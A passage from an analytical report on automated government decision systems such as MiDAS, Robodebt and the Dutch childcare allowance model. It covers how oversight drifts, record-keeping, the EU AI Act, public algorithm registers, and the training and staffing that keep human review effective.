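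Failing to reply is poor evidence of fraud, since the person may have moved or not understood the questions. A fraud investigator would normally want to know whether someone had lied on purpose, but the 10-day rule tested only whether the agency had received an answer in time.

About a third of the agency staff who dealt directly with the public lost their jobs. This left fewer people who could hear claimants' explanations, just as fraud accusations rose fivefold, to about 48,000. After criticism, the agency had to create new jobs to oversee the system and its data.

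The agency reversed 64% of fraud findings on review, which is well below the other estimates of false accusations that Calo and Citron cite. Such figures are comparable only if they cover the same kind of case. Suppose 90% of 800 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 30% of another 400 that a person had also looked at. The error rate would be 90% for the automated findings but 70% for all 1,200. A reversal also shows only that the agency no longer stood by its finding, not that the claimant was honest.

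Officials deliberately gave up human review, but they may not have intended the false accusations. They may have believed the software was better than their staff at finding fraud and failed to test that belief.

### A case closer to drift in the Netherlands

Giest and Klievink compare MiDAS with a model introduced by the Dutch tax authority department that paid childcare allowances. One of the department's teams looked for organised fraud and another decided individual families' claims. The model learned from correct and incorrect applications and gave each claim a risk score. It was meant to help select cases for closer examination, but officials involved described its purpose in different ways.

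The model's influence grew while the formal division of work stayed the same. The fraud team moved from looking for people who organised fraud to looking at parents. The officials who decided claims began to treat people with high scores as likely fraudsters. A parent who couldn't produce a receipt for a small amount might have to repay the whole allowance. The officials still had the formal power to decide differently, but they could not see why the model had scored someone as high risk.

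The model also sent the 100 highest-scoring cases to officials for checking, however risky those cases really were. Even if every parent filled in the forms more carefully the next year, the model would still send 100 cases, and an official who took selection as a sign of fraud would still suspect those parents.

Managers assumed that the separation between the two teams still held and did not notice that the model had weakened it. This is an example of drift of discretion. But not every change was gradual. Political leaders had demanded a crackdown on fraud, and senior officials had set targets that gave staff a reason not to question the scores. Tens of thousands of parents were treated unfairly, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

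### Warning signals and how they fail

An appeal makes someone look again at a decision, so appeal results can help reveal a failing check, but they are hard to interpret because few people appeal. Suppose an office raises 10,000 debts, 200 people appeal and 150 win (again with invented figures). Critics can say that 75% of appeals succeed, while managers can say that appeals overturned only 1.5% of all debts. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has checked the other 9,800 debts. Some people don't appeal because they accept the debt, but others are ill, afraid or unaware that they can.

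The reversal rate can also fall without decisions getting better. An office might settle strong appeals before a hearing and leave the tribunal with the weak ones. It might also record every reversal as due to new evidence from the claimant, so that the original decision never counts as a mistake. That would be especially misleading in a scheme like Robodebt, where officers would previously have obtained much of the new evidence themselves. If software decides the appeals, as in Michigan, a low success rate only shows that the software usually produces the same result on appeal as it did the first time.

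Complaints can arrive sooner than appeals and can cover problems that appeals don't, such as a website that doesn't work. But the number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain, and DHS made it harder by leaving the phone number off its letters. Press coverage can also increase complaints when the decisions haven't changed, so someone has to read the complaints.

A sudden change in the number of adverse decisions is easy to see, and the jump in fraud accusations under MiDAS should at least have led the agency to recheck some files. But officials could explain the increase as success because they had bought the system to find more fraud. MiDAS also searched the previous six years of claims, which could account for part of the rise.

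The reply rate to a letter can show whether a process that depends on replies will work. In the 2015 Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of recipients got in touch. The Department of Human Services could have read the silence as a sign that letters were going to old addresses or that people didn't understand them. Instead, the system used an averaged income figure when people didn't reply, so a lower reply rate would produce more debts and larger apparent savings.

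Staff are often the first to see that a particular result makes no sense. This check fails if managers don't want to hear about it, if staff have learned to defer to the tool, or if the agency has dismissed the people who used to talk to claimants.

The failure of an outside review can be more dangerous than the failure of other signals, because the review can reassure people who had doubts. After the Ombudsman reported, DHS could cite an independent finding in its favour. Rasmussen makes the general point that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A reviewer who depends on the agency for documents can't correct for what the agency leaves out.

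### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

One objection to this idea is that after a disaster, any series of small decisions looks like a path towards it. Investigators study the organisation that failed and rarely those that dropped the same check without harm. Rasmussen himself provides some evidence for this objection when he observes that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, even if everybody else did the same.

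*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's account of drift into a computer model, which reproduced the behaviour he had described. This suggests that his theory is coherent, but the researchers built the pressures he said cause drift into the model, so it can't show how common drift is in real organisations.

A fairer test is to ignore the outcome and ask what people could have known at the time and what they could reasonably have done about it.

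| Case | Signal | When it was available | Reasonable response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful | Late 2014 | Change the law or drop the method |
| Robodebt | About 60% of people in the pilots did not get in touch | 2015 | Find out why before automating |
| Robodebt | A tribunal ruled that the debts were unenforceable | 2017 | Appeal or stop |
| MiDAS | Fraud accusations rose fivefold | After the 2013 launch | Recheck a random sample by hand |
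| Dutch childcare allowance | Officials could not see the reasons for a risk score | While the model was in use | Give them the reasons, or stop treating the score as evidence |

The objection fails for Robodebt because the most important warning came before the scheme existed and required no statistics to understand. It is stronger for MiDAS, since a fivefold rise in accusations did not prove they were false, and a reasonable official might have expected some increase. But rechecking 100 files would probably have settled the question. If the true error rate had been 64%, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have contained more than 50 wrong findings.

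The objection is strongest for the Dutch case. An official could see that the scores came without reasons, but someone had to compare the work of two teams over time to notice that the fraud team was in effect influencing family payments. The organisation chart did not show this. People inside the department had noticed parts of the problem, but Giest and Klievink found that the department's structure and culture discouraged feedback, so managers may not have seen the whole problem.

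At NASA, knowing about the pattern did not prevent it from recurring. Vaughan's book had described it years before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after a piece of foam damaged its wing at launch. Columbia Magazine notes that the accident investigation echoed the findings about Challenger. To recognise drift before something goes wrong, an agency could write down, when it introduces a tool, the error rate at which it would stop using it. Managers could still raise that limit later, but they would have to do so openly, and they would have to compare each year's result with the limit, not only with the previous year's result.

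## Records that let later staff understand and change a system

An error limit that managers write down when they introduce a tool helps their successors only if those successors can find it and learn why it is there. The same is true of most of what the first staff knew. For example, a new manager in an office whose software can stop people's payments needs answers to some basic questions before she can control the software, and no single record contains all the answers.

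| What she needs to know | Where she should find it |
|---|---|
| What the tool is for, and what nobody may use it for | A statement of purpose or, for a bought tool, the vendor's instructions for use |
| Which law each rule applies | Tracing entries that link rules to sections of the statute |
| Why each threshold is where it is | The design rationale |
| Who may change the tool, and what they have changed so far | A version history with approvals |
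| What staff do with the output | A log of decisions and overrides |
| What a learned model was trained on and where it fails | A datasheet and a model card |
| How to switch it off | A shutdown procedure that staff have tried out |

Agencies can easily neglect to write a shutdown procedure, because a legal power to stop a system seems sufficient. In Australia, the software cancelled 45 people's payments after the head of the employment department had ordered a pause. A shutdown procedure should name who can order a stop, list every automated process that can trigger the penalty, and state what happens to cases already in the queue. It should also require someone to check the next morning that there are no new penalties.

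### Reasons and versions

*Design rationale* means the recorded reasons for a system's rules, thresholds, exclusions and safeguards. For example, Revenue NSW decided to hold back garnishee orders against people with vulnerability scores of 35% or more, rather than 51% or more. An invented entry for that decision might read: "We use 35% because the model misses people when staff have not recorded their hardship. We rejected 25% because it would have held back twice as many orders, mostly against people who could pay. We should reconsider the threshold if staff find hardship in more than one in ten people who score just below it."

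A newcomer can disagree with that entry and see what evidence would justify a change. An entry that reads "threshold set at 35% after consultation" gives her no reasoning to assess. The rejected option is probably the most valuable thing to record, because it doesn't appear in the code.

A version history lists each change to a system in order. Programmers' tools record changes to code automatically, but the record may show only that a number went from 51 to 35, and not who had the authority to change it or why. The history needs to include the reason for each change, the name of the person who approved it and a link to the tests it passed. It should also let staff reconstruct the rules that applied to a claimant on a given day, because an appeal may arrive years later. If the tool uses a language model, the history also has to cover changes to the prompt, which contains some of the rules,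 and to the model itself, which the vendor may replace.

### A tracing entry for the Australian cancellation rule

*Rule-to-statute tracing* links each rule in the software to the legal provision behind it. For the Australian cancellations, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* cites the Social Security (Administration) Act, a 2018 legal instrument called the Non-Compliance Determination, and a policy guide that had reached version 1.329 by May 2025. These can change at different times, and the software has to match all of them.

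The entry below shows how the department could have recorded the rule that cancelled payments, and how the 2022 amendment would have affected that entry. The law and the software's behaviour are real, but the owners and review arrangements are invented.

| Field | Before April 2022 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 42AF(2)(d): the Secretary "must" cancel | The Secretary "may" cancel |
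| Type of power | Duty | Discretion |
| Rule in the software | When an official records a third Penalty Zone failure without a reasonable excuse, cancel the payment | Same rule, which no longer matches the statute |
| Owners | Head of compliance policy at the department; head of operations at Services Australia | Both must approve a new rule |
| Test case | A job seeker misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse and turns up that afternoon. Expected result: the payment stops | Expected result: the system waits for an official to decide whether to stop the payment |
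| Trigger for review | Any bill or instrument that affects section 42AF, and otherwise every 12 months | The draft bill triggers a review in 2021 |

When somebody proposes new wording for section 42AF, staff search the entries for that section and send the draft to both owners. The stored text has "must" where the draft has "may". A computer can detect that difference without any information about the amendment's purpose, which matters because the department believed its processes could stay as they were. The owners then have to change "duty" to "discretion" and work out the new expected result for the test case. The existing software fails the test because it cancels the payment as soon as the official records the missed appointment.

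This would have brought the problem to two named people about a year before the amendment took effect. It might still not have been enough. Services Australia noticed in 2021 that "must" had disappeared, and dropped the matter after a meeting. An owner who was sure nothing had changed could also have written the wrong expected result, and the test would have passed. A failed or missing test therefore needs a consequence, such as switching the rule off on the day the new law starts unless both owners have recorded a legal basis for keeping it. An owner who was wrong would then at least have signed a specific false statement, which an auditor can find much more easily than an assumption two teams never discussed.

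According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the one thing the agencies did change to reflect the new discretion was the Non-Compliance Determination, a legal document directly connected to the cancellations. Nothing linked that document to the software. The department's audit and risk committee also received notice of new legislation twice a year. If those notices had included a list of failed tests, the committee could have learned of the problem within about six months of April 2022. The outside lawyers warned of it in September 2023.

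If each such entry took three hours to write (an invented figure), one person would need about seven months to cover the scheme's 370 or so business rules. That seems reasonable, given that a single unlawful rule led to more than A$936,000 in compensation.

### Logs of decisions and overrides

A decision log should contain enough to reconstruct a case: the data the tool used, the version that ran, what it recommended, what the operator could see, what the operator decided and when, and the reason for any override. At Revenue NSW, a log of when officials opened the report and the debtors' files would have helped the Ombudsman judge whether they had thought about a batch or just clicked, although someone can open a file without reading it.

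The design of a log can affect the decisions it records. If the software asks for a reason only when operators disagree with it, agreeing is quicker, and some operators will agree for that reason. An office can reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where staff accept the output. If an office has 10,000 cases and 100 overrides a year (again invented), and a reason takes three minutes to write, explaining the overrides would take five hours a year, and explaining 5% of the accepted cases would take about 25 more. The extra notes are worth that time because they can reveal problems that the override rate can't. For example, if nearly all of them read "agree with score", staff may not be checking the cases themselves.

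### Model cards and datasheets

A *datasheet* describes a dataset, including who collected it and why, who is missing from it, and which uses it doesn't suit. A *model card* describes a trained model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and how often the model makes mistakes, ideally with separate figures for different groups of people. Machine learning researchers proposed both in the late 2010s. They took the idea of the datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers supply one listing a component's operating limits. Developers of large AI models now commonly publish model cards, or longer *system cards* that cover a whole product and the safety tests they ran on it.

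A datasheet for Revenue NSW's vulnerability model would have shown later managers that its training examples came only from people staff had already noticed were in hardship.

Model cards are less helpful for a general-purpose language model, because its developer can't know how often it will be right on a particular task, such as judging whether a family has moved abroad. An agency that uses the model for such a task has to measure the error rate itself and add it to its own records.

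### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes some of these records compulsory for *high-risk* systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide whether people can get or keep essential benefits. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. An agency that builds its own tool is both. The 2024 text of the Act divides the main duties between them as follows.

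| Record | Provider | Deployer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Writes it before the system goes on the market or into service, and keeps it up to date | No duty to write it | 10 years from that point |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Builds the system so that it records events automatically, and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls | A period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
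| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 26) | Supplies them, covering purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and how to interpret the logs | Uses the system in line with them | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |

The technical documentation must explain the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and describe changes over the system's lifetime. This is close to a design rationale, but the provider writes it mainly for regulators and has no general duty to give it to the deployer. An agency that buys a tool may therefore get instructions without reasons, so it should ask for them in the contract. Its position would be much weaker ten years later, when the provider may no longer have to keep the documentation.

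Six months is short for logs of decisions about benefits. The unlawful Australian cancellations went on for 27 months, and reviewers later had to reconstruct events up to three years old. An agency can keep logs for longer, but data protection law requires it to justify doing so because logs contain personal data. A sensible minimum would be the period in which a claimant can appeal or the agency can reclaim money.

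These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products (Leaseurope, 2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

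The Omnibus also simplifies registration for providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk even though it falls in one of the listed areas. They must still write down their assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and a national authority can ask to see it. The written assessment also helps later staff, since it records the assumptions under which the lighter rules apply.

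The Act will not cover many of the tools that cause drift, so agencies that want good records of their oldest rule engines will have to keep them voluntarily. It covers AI, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Australian cancellation software would probably be outside it. Under the 2024 text, systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

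### How a new purpose can make a deployer the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The deployer also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk. A new purpose that the original assessment didn't cover can count as a substantial modification.

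In the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker added a question about moving abroad to a prompt for summarising letters. Summarising letters is probably not high-risk. But if the office starts using the answers to that question to decide whose benefits to stop, it has very likely given the system a high-risk purpose and become its provider. It must then produce technical documentation, set up a quality management system and have the system's conformity with the Act assessed.

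The office might not be able to do this. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if the provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The office could then be legally responsible for explaining a model it cannot examine. This is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden uses where staff edit the prompt, and to require approval for every edit. Making the office responsible is sensible, since whoever chooses the new purpose is acting as a designer, but the rule only works if somebody notices that the purpose has changed.

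### How far governments keep public records

A public register lets outsiders see which tools an agency uses. The UK has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template and website for describing tools that influence decisions about the public. The government published it in 2021 and made it mandatory in 2025 for departments and for public bodies that deal with the public. The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, counted just over 70 records around May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by April 2026.

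Departments kept their promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools within the rules that they had identified by March of that year. The target left out the public bodies attached to departments, as well as any tool that a department identified after March, so the Government Digital Service overstates the result when it calls it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. In February 2026 the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *Government Departments* (2026) that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use. Without a total count, nobody can say what share of the tools the 125 records cover.

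The ATRS is government policy, not law. Murray explained that the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. This gives the team a strong incentive when it buys a tool, but a much weaker one when it later lowers a threshold or finds a new use for the tool, because neither change needs a new budget.

The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined. Of the descriptions, 41 were classed as high-risk, 653 as "impactful" and the rest as "other". About two in five of the 342 municipalities had published nothing, although more than half of those had joined. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Maastricht none. These gaps are hard to interpret because a small municipality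 may have few algorithms to describe.

Individual agencies' inventories are more informative because they include a total. In 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that the tax administration had 84 impactful algorithms, of which it had dealt with 39, and that it had published 35 descriptions. The ministry planned to finish the tax administration's entries that year. It did not expect to finish those of the benefits service, which pays the childcare allowance, until 2026, five years after the allowance scandal brought down the government.

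Australia's national information regulator looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published guidelines on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One agency said it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. A register limited to AI would omit such a calculator, and would also have omitted the software behind the unlawful cancellations.

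The new manager would find only some of the answers they need in even a complete register. Each entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register shows its status, its category and the date it last changed. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the healthcare inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. An outsider can learn from it that the tool exists and roughly what it does. But an inspector who has to change the tree needs to know why each branch is there. An agency may have good reason to keep those explanations internal, since a care provider could use them to avoid inspection.

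### Records that go stale, or that nobody reads

Keeping records up to date is harder than writing them. If one rule in 20 changed each year and nobody updated the entries, about 40% of them, or roughly 150 out of 370, would be wrong after ten years. Wrong entries can be worse than none, because a newcomer can't tell them from accurate ones. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs warned parliament that its count of impactful algorithms might already have changed by the time it reported, partly because teams redesign them. Responsibility for a body the ministry had included in the same plan had also passed to another ministry, so the owner's name can go out of date too.

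Limited staff time is also an obstacle. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment pointed out that registering algorithms takes up the time of IT staff, who are scarce and also have old systems to modernise. An agency that makes them fill in forms nobody uses will get poor forms and slower repairs.

The best solution to both problems is to make updating the record part of changing the system. If the system blocks a new rule until its tracing entry, reason and test are complete, the programmer updates the entry while the facts are fresh. Canada's impact assessment follows the same principle, since departments must update it when a system's functions change. Software can also run all the test cases every night and report any result that differs from the record. This catches emergency fixes that someone made without updating the tracing entry, but it doesn't catch changes in the law,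 so something outside the software must prompt those updates. People who distrust the agency's version history can keep their own. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of Australian agencies' AI statements and compares the wording.

Records may go unread, but an agency can force at least one reading by letting a tool's authorisation expire, say after two years, unless a named official renews it. The official would have to confirm that the purpose, the law and the population are still the same, and that the error rate is below the limit set at the start. In a benefits system, it is safer to let the power to cancel or reclaim payments lapse while the payments continue, so that nobody goes without money because an official missed a deadline.

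Expiry can also become a formality if extensions are easy to get. Vota (2026) reports in *USA* that the US government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 AI uses. Agencies had flagged 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety, and 206 of those got extra time to put the required safeguards in place. Vota calls this a 91% non-compliance rate, which is a little unfair because an agency with an approved extension may be following the rules. But a deadline puts little pressure on anyone when nine in ten systems get an extension. An agency could allow one extension, publish the reason and suspend the tool's adverse actions in the meantime.

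The objection from tacit knowledge is harder to answer. Naur's compiler team had full documentation and still missed the point of the design, and a tidier template would probably not have helped. Records can convey more of this understanding if they include real cases as well as rules. A newcomer would learn more about what "vulnerable" meant at Revenue NSW from twenty difficult cases, with the original staff's reasoning, than from a definition and a cut-off. She can decide each case before reading the answer, then discuss any disagreements with a colleague who remembers the design, while the agency still has one.

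## Training, staffing and review that keep human authority usable

Working through twenty old cases with an experienced colleague can teach a newcomer what a tool's designers intended. To use that knowledge, she also has to notice when the tool is wrong, have time to look into it and be free to act on what she finds. Agencies can help her in many ways, most of them cheap, but much of the evidence for these measures comes from other jobs or from laboratory experiments.

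A hypothetical benefits office shows how much staff time review can take. Its tool recommends stopping about 1,200 payments a month, and six officials decide whether to follow the recommendations. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the reviews take 400 hours a month. The office limits each official to 12 reviews a day, or four hours' work. Over 20 working days the team could review 1,440 cases, which leaves 80 hours for training and checks.

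### Training in the law and in the tool's mistakes

Some officials follow a tool because they don't know the law gives them a choice, as happened in Australia after "must" became "may" in the law. The Ombudsman there recommended annual training in administrative law and discretion. A useful session would give officials a case that the law allows them to decide either way, and have each write down a decision with reasons before the group discusses it. If everyone chooses the tool's answer and gives its score as the reason, the trainer has found a problem that attendance records would miss. Two hours a month per official would take 12 hours of the invented office's time each month. Direct evidence that such training changes decisions is hard to find, and the training can only help where the software lets officials choose.

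Other officials know they can disagree with the tool but have never seen it fail. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends training people on a sample of cases the tool got wrong, and cites research on industrial process control in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. This is plausible, because an official who accepts a bad recommendation in training and then sees the payroll record that contradicted it knows what to look for next time.

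According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Experience doesn't remove it either. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were. An office that trains only its new recruits therefore leaves out experienced staff who need the training just as much.

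Explaining the tool's output can make people's decisions worse. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. Training should therefore include cases in which the tool gives a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The office also has to replace its training cases when the tool changes, or staff will keep looking for mistakes that the tool no longer makes.

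### Practice without the tool, and planted errors

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had interrupted the airspeed readings, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots failed to recognise and correct a stall. The EDPS attributes the crash partly to the pilots' lack of training in flying without automated help. One accident can't show how much practice would have been enough, but it illustrates why people need to keep practising a task that a machine usually does for them.

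The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes periodic tests of how staff decide without the system. A related method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's answer. Green, who doubts most forms of human review, cites experiments in which this method improved how people worked with algorithms, so it has better support than most alternatives.

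In the invented office, officials receive a file only when the tool recommends stopping the payment, so they would know the recommendation even if it were hidden. The office therefore has to mix in some claims that the tool didn't flag. Suppose each official gets ten unlabelled files a month, five flagged and five not. The flagged files need a review anyway, so the exercise adds only ten hours of work a month across the team. The office could also find cases the tool has missed.

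The unlabelled files can help managers interpret a high rate of agreement. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could reflect a good tool or uncritical officers. If officials in the benefits office agree with 97% of the recommendations they can see, but would stop the payment in only 80% of the flagged cases they decide without seeing the recommendation, it is probably influencing them. Someone still has to examine the cases to find out whether it improves or worsens their decisions.

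Planted errors address a different weakness, which is that people stop looking for something they rarely find. At airports, Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional dangerous items into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people alert but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

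Checking a suitcase for a gun also has a clear right answer, which many benefits cases don't. The office can plant a file in which a payroll record disproves the tool's claim that someone has moved abroad. It can't easily plant one to test how officials judge whether stopping a sick person's payment would be fair, because good officials might disagree. Planted cases therefore show whether officials read the evidence, but little about how they use their discretion.

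If each official reviewed four planted files a month, the team would spend eight hours a month on them, and each official would have seen 48 after a year. If someone caught 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which is too wide to rank six colleagues. For the whole team's 288 files, it would be about five points. The office can therefore use the results to track the team's performance and give individuals feedback, but it would be unwise to discipline anyone over them.

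### Reasons, second opinions and protected time

The invented office could ask officials to give reasons for a random 5% of their agreements with the tool, as well as for overrides. Giving reasons for those agreements would take about three hours a month. The official should have to name a fact from the file that isn't in the tool's summary, such as "no reply to two letters, and the school confirms the children left in March". Green notes that some agencies already require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and wants researchers to test whether this helps.

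A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, provided they work independently. If the second reviewer sees the first decision, they may defer to it just as the first reviewer deferred to the tool. The EDPS checklist recommends independent decisions by more than one person when the result has legal effects or a serious impact on someone's rights. Reviewing everything twice would take the invented office another 400 hours a month. It could instead recheck about 60 accepted cases, which takes 20 hours, and reserve double review for cases where a stoppage could make someone homeless. Rechecking a sample after the decisions are made can reveal a pattern of errors, but it doesn't help families whose files weren't sampled.

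The training, blind files, planted errors, written reasons and rechecks together take 53 hours a month, about 13% on top of the reviews. They fit into the 80 spare hours as long as nobody leaves. If one official leaves, the remaining five can review exactly 1,200 cases a month and have no time for anything else. Every claimant still gets a full 20-minute review, so nobody complains when the training stops. If a second official leaves, the team can review only 960 cases, and the manager will be tempted to cut each review to 16 minutes.

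The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight work. The workload limit works only if the office has decided in advance what to do when the work exceeds it. In this office, payments should continue until an official has time to review the case. The office will overpay some people and may not recover all the money, but the overpayments give managers a reason to replace the missing staff.

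Even officials who have enough time may not feel free to disagree with the tool. According to the EDPS, local managers in some of the Polish employment offices that used the profiling tool discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and tended to put their company's interests first. Training is unlikely to counteract a manager who makes it clear which result they want, so the office must not set targets for how many payments officials stop or how often they agree with the tool.

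### Handover and authority that expires

A successor should propose changes to the tool and decide difficult cases while the departing colleague is still there to object. Naur's original compiler team could spot its successors' mistakes because it was still around. A meeting on the colleague's last day is a poor way to pass on an understanding of the tool. A month's overlap costs a month's extra salary. The only evidence for this method is Naur's experience. The method also fails when people leave suddenly, so at least two people should know the reasons for each important threshold.

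An official can also stay in the job but lose the ability to decide without the tool. An agency could let each official's authority to approve recommendations lapse after a year unless they have completed the legal training and blind cases and discussed any errors with a colleague. It should spread the renewal dates over the year. If they all fall on the same day, refusing renewals could leave a manager with no one to approve recommendations, so the manager will probably renew everyone.

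According to the EDPS, the legal scholar Johann Laux goes further and proposes term limits or rotation for people who supervise automated systems, to stop them from becoming too close to the institution or the supplier. But rotation adds turnover, and the team loses knowledge when people leave. The invented office could replace one reviewer every six months, so that each serves three years and the team always has some experienced members. Even this would probably do more harm than good in a small team that already loses people quickly.

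### What Canada and the European Union require

Canada gives departments different duties depending on how much harm a tool could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal tools that assist officials as well as to those that replace them. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The result places the tool on one of four levels. The version of the Directive from April 2023 sets these requirements:

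| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical impact | Little or none, reversible and brief | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Very high, irreversible and permanent |
| Staff training | None required | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Expert peer review | None required | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
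| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval to operate | None required | None required | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments can also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. They must update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the tool's functions or scope change. A department that has used a tool only to choose which files to open first, and then starts using it to stop payments, might therefore move up a level and have to add training and a human decision.

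A family whose benefit stops for six weeks can lose their flat over unpaid rent, and repaying the benefit later doesn't give them the flat back. A department could still argue that the stoppage is short-term and reversible because it can repay the money, and so classify the decision as level II. The software could then make the decision alone, and staff would need only documentation.

The 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required recurring training only at level IV, although staff at level III also forget their training and change jobs. The Government of Canada's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed training for each role at every level, recurring at levels III and IV. It would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct the system.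 The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies.

In the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse their output and stop them. Article 26(2) requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 4 covers AI more generally and requires providers and organisations using AI to take measures to ensure that their staff have sufficient *AI literacy*, the knowledge to use AI and judge its risks. The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal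 would have replaced this duty with encouragement from the Commission and national governments, so organisations should check the Act's current wording before relying on Article 4.

The EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let the reviewer override its output, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the agency to use that power, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS takes these conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, though that paper lists self-control instead of agency. Canada's Directive covers the first condition best at levels III and IV, where a person must make the decision, and its training and documentation requirements help with the second. The AI Act also covers agency, at least formally, by requiring that reviewers have authority and support. Neither deals much with intentions, and a government agency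 could follow both and still reward its managers for stopping as many payments as possible.

### Green's argument that human review often fails

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were enacted or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, others require that people be able to depart from the algorithm, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise which outputs are wrong. People mostly can't, so they accept inaccurate advice and reject accurate advice. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

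A tool can also change how people weigh evidence without their noticing. In experiments with simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score made judges, law students and members of the public give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge may believe they considered everything before looking at the score, when the score had already changed what seemed important to them. This undermines the idea that an official can simply combine a tool's prediction with their own broader view of the case.

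Green's other objection is that human review makes bad tools acceptable and shifts blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigation was careless, but Green holds the people who chose the technology more responsible than the officers who used it.

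He proposes that an agency justify a tool before adopting it, starting with whether the use is acceptable at all. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and whether the tool is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the software can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the tool improves their decisions.

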